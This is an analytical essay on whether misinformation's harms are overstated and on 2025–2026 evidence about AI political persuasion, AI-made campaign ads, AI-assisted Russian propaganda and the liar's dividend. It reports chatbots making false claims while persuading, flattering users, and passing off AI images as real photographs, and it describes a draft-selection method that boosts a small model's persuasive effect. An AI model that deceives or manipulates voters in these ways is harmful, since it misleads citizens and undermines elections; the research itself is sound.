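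Tay and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that, if misinformation were merely a symptom, eliminating it would change nothing. That implication is absurd, but few sceptics claim that misinformation has no effect. They dispute the size of the effect, and a harm that is hard to measure may be either small or large.

Budak and colleagues offer some reasons to expect a small effect. Effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so they are less likely to build up in people who see false content only occasionally. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, three months without an algorithmic feed had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, even though those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the algorithm. Budak and colleagues accept that a longer trial might find something different. They also say that probably nobody can measure social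 media's overall effect on society, any more than they could measure television's.

*(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (Adams, 2023) questions whether researchers have established the link between false beliefs and harmful behaviour. Ecker and colleagues disagree, but a consensus statement on health misinformation by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) still lists the extent to which misinformation affects real-world behaviour as a significant open question.

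The two camps are closer on concentrated harm than their titles suggest. Low average exposure is little comfort if the few people who consume most of the extreme material are the ones likely to act on it. Budak and colleagues agree that the risk is greatest in this group, cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes, and want regulators to hold platforms accountable for serving this group such material. Small groups can also spread false and misleading material to everyone else. Berger (2024) describes a study of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter in which a cluster of 2,107 users, about 0.3%, drove the spread of false and misleading political news.

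Sceptics and disinformation researchers disagree about how extremist content affects people who seek it out. Heavy viewers of extremist YouTube channels tend to have high levels of racial resentment already, and only 0.4% of the site's algorithmic recommendations pointed to such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the January 2021 riot at the Capitol, its users moved to similar sites. Tay and colleagues reply that strengthening an existing attitude can still be harmful. Kuo and Marwick give the example of Dylann Roof, who searched Google for "black on white crime", found white supremacist propaganda, and later murdered worshippers at a Black church in Charleston. Roof might have killed without reading it, but such cases could occur without showing up in an average across millions of users.

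### The vaccine study both sides can cite

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts (also one of Budak's co-authors) and David Rand tested several of these points in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024). They wanted to know how much Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against Covid-19 in early 2021. A post's total effect depends on how much it sways each viewer and how many people view it, so they estimated the two separately.

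For the first, they ran survey experiments with 18,725 people, who saw vaccine-related items and then said how likely they were to get vaccinated. False items lowered intentions, and so did true items implying the vaccine was dangerous. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's data on how many of its roughly 233 million American users had seen each link.

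Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The model predicted that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user and the unflagged ones by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. Across all American users, that is equivalent to fewer than 120,000 people changing their minds because of the flagged links and about 5.3 million because of the unflagged ones. A single *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had nearly 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

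Sceptics can cite the 0.05 points, since outright falsehoods reached few people and barely changed the total, so deleting them all would have achieved very little. Ecker's side can reply that the 2.28 points suggest misleading content matters a great deal and that researchers who study fake-news sites have focused on the wrong material.

I think the study slightly favours Ecker's side, because it finds a large effect from content that their broader definition includes. But it also shows how awkward that definition is, because the *Tribune* story was accurate. The doctor had died and the authorities were investigating. If a newspaper had kept quiet about it, readers would have had a good reason to distrust the next report that vaccines were safe. An editor could have said in the headline that such deaths are rare, but that would be a change to journalism more than to content moderation.

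The 2.28 points are also a prediction. People reported their intentions immediately after reading, and the model assumes that these effects carry over to a busy news feed and add up across views. On the other hand, the Facebook data covered only links, so the study missed photos, videos and text posts, which may have carried cruder falsehoods.

### Who gains from scepticism

Bernstein asked who profits from alarm about disinformation, and researchers can ask who profits from scepticism. Facebook benefited early. According to *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, Lawfare's page for a podcast on which Bernstein appeared, the company's public relations staff cited his essay, which surprised him. His argument was hardly a defence of Facebook, and a few weeks later he discussed it on a Vox podcast under the title *How Big Tech benefits from the disinformation panic*. But a firm under attack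 for spreading lies could use an article that doubted the power of those lies. Sceptics can fairly answer that this has no bearing on whether the article was right.

Researchers have suffered much more from a political campaign against what its leaders call the "censorship-industrial complex". *Disinformation and the Intercept* (2023), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, who is friendly with some of the campaign's targets, traces it to an October 2022 article in the online magazine *The Intercept*. The article described a secret government effort to influence the platforms, although most of its documents were already public. It said a federal advisory committee had issued a call to "closely monitor" social media, but that phrase does not appear in the committee's report. The article's claims then fed the Twitter Files, a series of stories based on internal documents that Elon Musk gave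 to chosen journalists, and an investigation by the Republican congressman Jim Jordan. Activists sued Kate Starbird of the University of Washington and Alex Stamos and Renée DiResta of Stanford.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the government, because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. The Court did not decide how much pressure officials may lawfully put on platforms. The same month, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Stanford was dismantling its Internet Observatory, where Stamos and DiResta had worked. Stanford denied giving in to outside pressure and said the observatory's founding grants were running out.

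In April 2025, after Trump returned to office, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research, saying the work could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including campaigners against online hate and disinformation, and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor. In *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here’s how we can fight back*, Lewandowsky remarks that one side of American politics seems more threatened by research on misinformation than by misinformation itself.

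Bernstein accused researchers of exaggeration, whereas the campaign accuses them of helping the state to silence conservatives. The second charge could be true or false whatever effects disinformation has. Farrell's account of how the campaign began does not mention Bernstein. It relies on Mike Masnick's rebuttal of the *Intercept* story, and Masnick's site, Techdirt, had praised "Bad News". It was therefore possible to accept Bernstein's argument and reject the campaign's.

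Scepticism about disinformation and the campaign against disinformation research do sometimes appear together. In *An Object Lesson in Bad-Faith Media*, DiResta describes a writer who introduced an interview on the "collapse of the censorship regime" by citing the figure of 126 million as proof that claims of Russian interference were overblown. He attributed the number to her report, but it was Facebook's own estimate. Siegel (2023), in *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century*, an essay that entered the Senate record, went from doubting the threat to calling it a hoax. These cases are evidence that scepticism was useful to the campaign, but not that Bernstein's essay started it, and the documents and lawsuits that drove it came from elsewhere.

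Sceptics reasonably worry about state power. *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024), which defends the field, reports that governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016. Olga Belogolova, who once led Meta's policy on influence operations, recalls European officials asking the company to remove individual accounts because they disliked the content.

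### Warnings against hype from specialists

Belogolova is also one of several specialists who think exaggeration helps propagandists. She, Thomas Rid, Gavin Wilde and Lee Foster argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2024, and all but Foster explained it to Hendrix (2024) in *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts*. Rid, a historian of Russian intelligence operations, said that Washington ignored Russian interference until November 2016 and was overstating it within about a year. When she worked at Facebook, Belogolova received a stream of reports about supposed Russian campaigns, most of which turned out to be Americans arguing with one another.

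Just before the 2018 midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, put up a website that anyone could easily trace to it. There it told Americans, in capital letters, that they were powerless to stop the threat. Its operators apparently hoped that a reputation for influence would itself give them some influence. Rid added that contractors near both Moscow and Washington make money by overstating what these operations achieve.

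Rid gave a recent example of how the overstatement happens. A journalist wanted him to confirm that Russia had successfully planted a false story about Ukrainian officials buying yachts. Rid searched for two minutes and found versions of the rumour on X from before Russian operators supposedly began pushing it. The journalist had already published an article describing the operation as a success.

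Rid and his co-authors distance themselves from Jordan and Musk and defend research on influence operations. Rid says that calling disinformation a hoax also helps hostile governments, because people who deny a threat are easier to influence. At Meta, Belogolova tried to have the company report on such operations so regularly that the reports became boring, and she sometimes pointed out that the operators were bad at their jobs.

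They also think the focus on social media has distracted people from a more effective tactic, stealing and leaking documents. The emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats in 2016 drew little attention on social media until journalists picked them up. When hackers leaked material from Emmanuel Macron's campaign in 2017, a French media blackout was in force, and reporters wrote mainly about who had done the hacking.

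## What experiments and elections since 2024 show about AI

In July 2025, Simon and Altay called fears about AI and elections overblown. Much of their evidence on AI persuasion came from single messages that people read without replying. Researchers have since tested chatbots that argue back, and American campaigns have started spending heavily on AI-made advertising. The new evidence bears on whether AI persuades people better than older methods, whether it reaches them, and whether it makes them doubt true information.

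### Does AI persuade better?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of the new experiments. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about politics, covering 707 issues in total. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, people who chatted with a model moved 9.4 points further towards its side than a control group that had no such conversation.

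A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the older experiments probably understated what chatbots can do. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained. But the sceptics were right about personalisation. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information about each person's views, or trained them on such information, the effect grew by less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the much larger British study.

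The amount of information in a chat mattered more. Models told to pile up facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but for one version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to supply more information. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that if a chatbot needs a million facts, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion, since one model's claims became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

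Simon and Altay had doubted that AI companies would let political parties use their chatbots for persuasion, but a campaign could use a method like the one in the British study without any AI company's permission. The researchers took a small, freely available model and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

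Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. Few of the American participants changed how they planned to vote, *Science News* reported, perhaps because most already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. In all three countries, chatbots made more false claims when they supported right-leaning candidates,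 although the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

To test whether chatbots are more persuasive than good human campaigners, and not just adverts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did.

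Speed explains most of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

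These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Sceptics can also reply that the researchers paid people to sit through a political argument, which few voters would do for free. A campaign has to spend money to find its own listeners. Participants in the 2025 British study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, and on average they stayed for seven, but they had signed up for a survey. In Lin's experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes.

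In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it costs to win supporters with a chatbot. Kalla also co-wrote the review of campaign contact that found an average effect of zero. In a survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the AI's running costs. If 5% of those conversations produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $74, compared with an estimated $100 for ordinary video adverts. Recruiting people through the survey platform Prolific would lower the chatbot's cost per supporter to $48,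 but Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users.

This comparison strongly favours the chatbot. It assumes that chats work as well in real life as in a survey but that video adverts lose 99% of their effect, which was the most pessimistic guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted. The median expert thought adverts would keep 14% of their effect, which would cut their cost to about $7 per supporter. However, the chatbot was probably weak. It wrote about 258 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the AI in the 2026 study wrote in an average reply. It also used techniques from door-to-door canvassing, which did worse in the 2025 British study than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

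The average shift across an electorate equals the effect of one conversation, times the share of voters who have one, times the share of the effect that lasts until election day. The result therefore depends heavily on reach. Suppose, in round numbers, that a conversation moves people 10 points and 40% of that lasts. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to chat, just under 1% of those who saw the advert said at least two things to the chatbot. If 1% of voters have a conversation, the average shift is 10 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.04 points. If a quarter of voters do, it is 10 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1 point. For a well-known candidate, if a conversation moves people 3 points and a third of that lasts, the average shift is only 0.25 points even when a quarter of voters have one.

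These are points on a scale of opinion, so the shift in votes could be smaller or larger. The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. If rival campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out.

### Does it reach people?

Chen's adverts had to persuade strangers to start a conversation, but many people already talk to chatbots by choice. Simon and Altay cited a 2025 survey of 46 countries and territories in which 7% of respondents got news from AI, and they expected the share to grow. In August 2026, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, told Hendrix that about half of Americans used chatbots and one in four did so daily (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). His figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show how much the share getting news from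 AI has grown. But with that many users, chatbots' answers about an election could now reach much of the electorate without advertising.

The chatbots' answers give sceptics some support. Norden's team posed as believers in election conspiracy theories and pressed the major chatbots to agree with them. Every chatbot disputed every theory, usually while praising the user's patriotism or concern for democracy, but one response in three got a factual detail wrong. Fact-checkers had already answered these old theories many times, so a new rumour on election night would be a harder test.

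This good behaviour depends on the companies that make the chatbots. Simon and Altay conceded that a company might slant its own system, though they expected a backlash if it was caught. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that these companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. They also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports weaken another premise of the 2025 paper, that personalised persuasion would have to come through a company's own chatbot or through ordinary adverts and posts.

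Simon and Altay also doubted that AI companions would change many people's politics, because even long-term romantic partners rarely seem to change each other's. Their guess is reasonable, but couples tend to agree about politics before they meet, so they have less to disagree about. The experiments so far tested short chats, not relationships that last for months, so they don't settle the question.

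Propagandists who run websites have used AI for longer. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites with minor changes. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the switch because the published text sometimes contained traces of the model's instructions, including a note that an article took "a cynical tone" about NATO.

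The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak, and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones. So AI let the operators publish more without losing quality, but it didn't make their articles more convincing. The researchers can't rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time.

They measured what the site published, not how many people read it, so their findings do not contradict the sceptics' argument that extra supply does not create demand. But DC Weekly is evidence against Simon and Altay's claim that AI can do little for a sender's reputation. Most of the rewritten articles were there to make an invented outlet look real, so that it could pass off more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including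 members of Congress, repeated a story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. It is unclear how much the site helped the story spread, because Thomas Rid found earlier yacht rumours on X.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of more ambitious campaigns by "swarms" of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in online communities. *Science* published the warning in 2026, and its 20 or so signatories include the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Rand, who worked on the British and American chatbot experiments. In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) extended the warning to Africa in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*.

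The evidence behind the warning concerns the separate abilities a swarm would need. AI can expand propaganda without making it less credible, and people rate some AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. The claim that a swarm could combine these abilities and sway a population is a forecast, and Schroeder and Cha's team say its impact is "not predetermined". If it worked, a swarm would avoid much of the expense that Chen measured, because its accounts could join existing conversations. It would still have to get past the platforms' checks on fake accounts and attract people's attention.

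Campaigns with money can buy an audience. Linzer and Harper warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability, and campaign advertising has since changed a great deal. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Nieman Lab item by Deck (2026) that cites Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Simon and Altay's observation that campaigns used AI mostly for minor jobs, such as drafting emails, is therefore out of date.

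The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI. Ridout and Franz (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Some videos just use AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, but an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for senator in Texas, showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave.

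Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may mislead even voters who recognise them as AI. Experiments support this view. Chen's chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Labelling the undisclosed videos as AI might therefore have done little to reduce their influence, though voters may still have a right to know.

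The $187 million is the cost of showing the ads, and campaigns would presumably have spent much of it on ordinary ads without AI. Neither that figure nor the election result shows whether AI made the ads more effective. Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but they might have lost more seats without the ads. The Paxton case fits one of the sceptics' main claims, that a politician's willingness to mislead matters more than the tools. It also shows that AI gives such a politician a new option, since Paxton's campaign could make Talarico appear to say what it wanted without hiring a lookalike.

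In Japan, AI helped launch a political party without deceiving anyone. The engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI version of himself that answered voters' questions, and came fifth out of 56 candidates. According to *Synthetic political actors*, the party that grew out of his campaign, Team Mirai, won one seat in the upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, with 3.8 million votes in the proportional ballot. AI alone doesn't seem to have been the attraction, since a rival who wanted to put AI at the centre of government got only 2,761 votes in the Tokyo election.

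### Does it weaken trust in true information?

AI fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them. Once voters know that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake. Researchers call this advantage for dishonest politicians the "liar's dividend". Ridout fears more broadly that voters will decide "I'm not going to believe anything" and stop basing their votes on facts.

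The best evidence for the liar's dividend comes from five experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician's response. Dismissing the report as misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked mainly against written reports and largely failed against video. It did not reduce participants' trust in the media generally.

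Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians lied about evidence long before AI, and whether voters believe a denial depends mostly on whether they already trust the person making it. Journalists can also check a disputed video against witnesses and other footage. The Schiff experiments partly support the sceptics, because a politician could call a newspaper story false whether or not convincing deepfakes existed. But the team ran these experiments by 2023, when AI video was much cruder. If voters trusted video because it was hard to fake, denials of video evidence may work better now.

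The evidence for a general loss of trust is weaker. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a short deepfake clip found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. The researchers did not check whether the doubt lasted. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a warning about AI reduced trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly protect people from the misleading article. Correcting the article's claims afterwards worked better. The warning therefore had a drawback and little benefit, though distrust of AI-generated text is not the same as distrust of accurate news.

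Simon and Altay hoped that better detection tools would help people tell real images from fake ones. Many people will probably ask a chatbot instead, and Norden's team found that chatbots often described AI-generated images as real, including images they had made themselves. The chatbots sometimes credited these images to real photographers.
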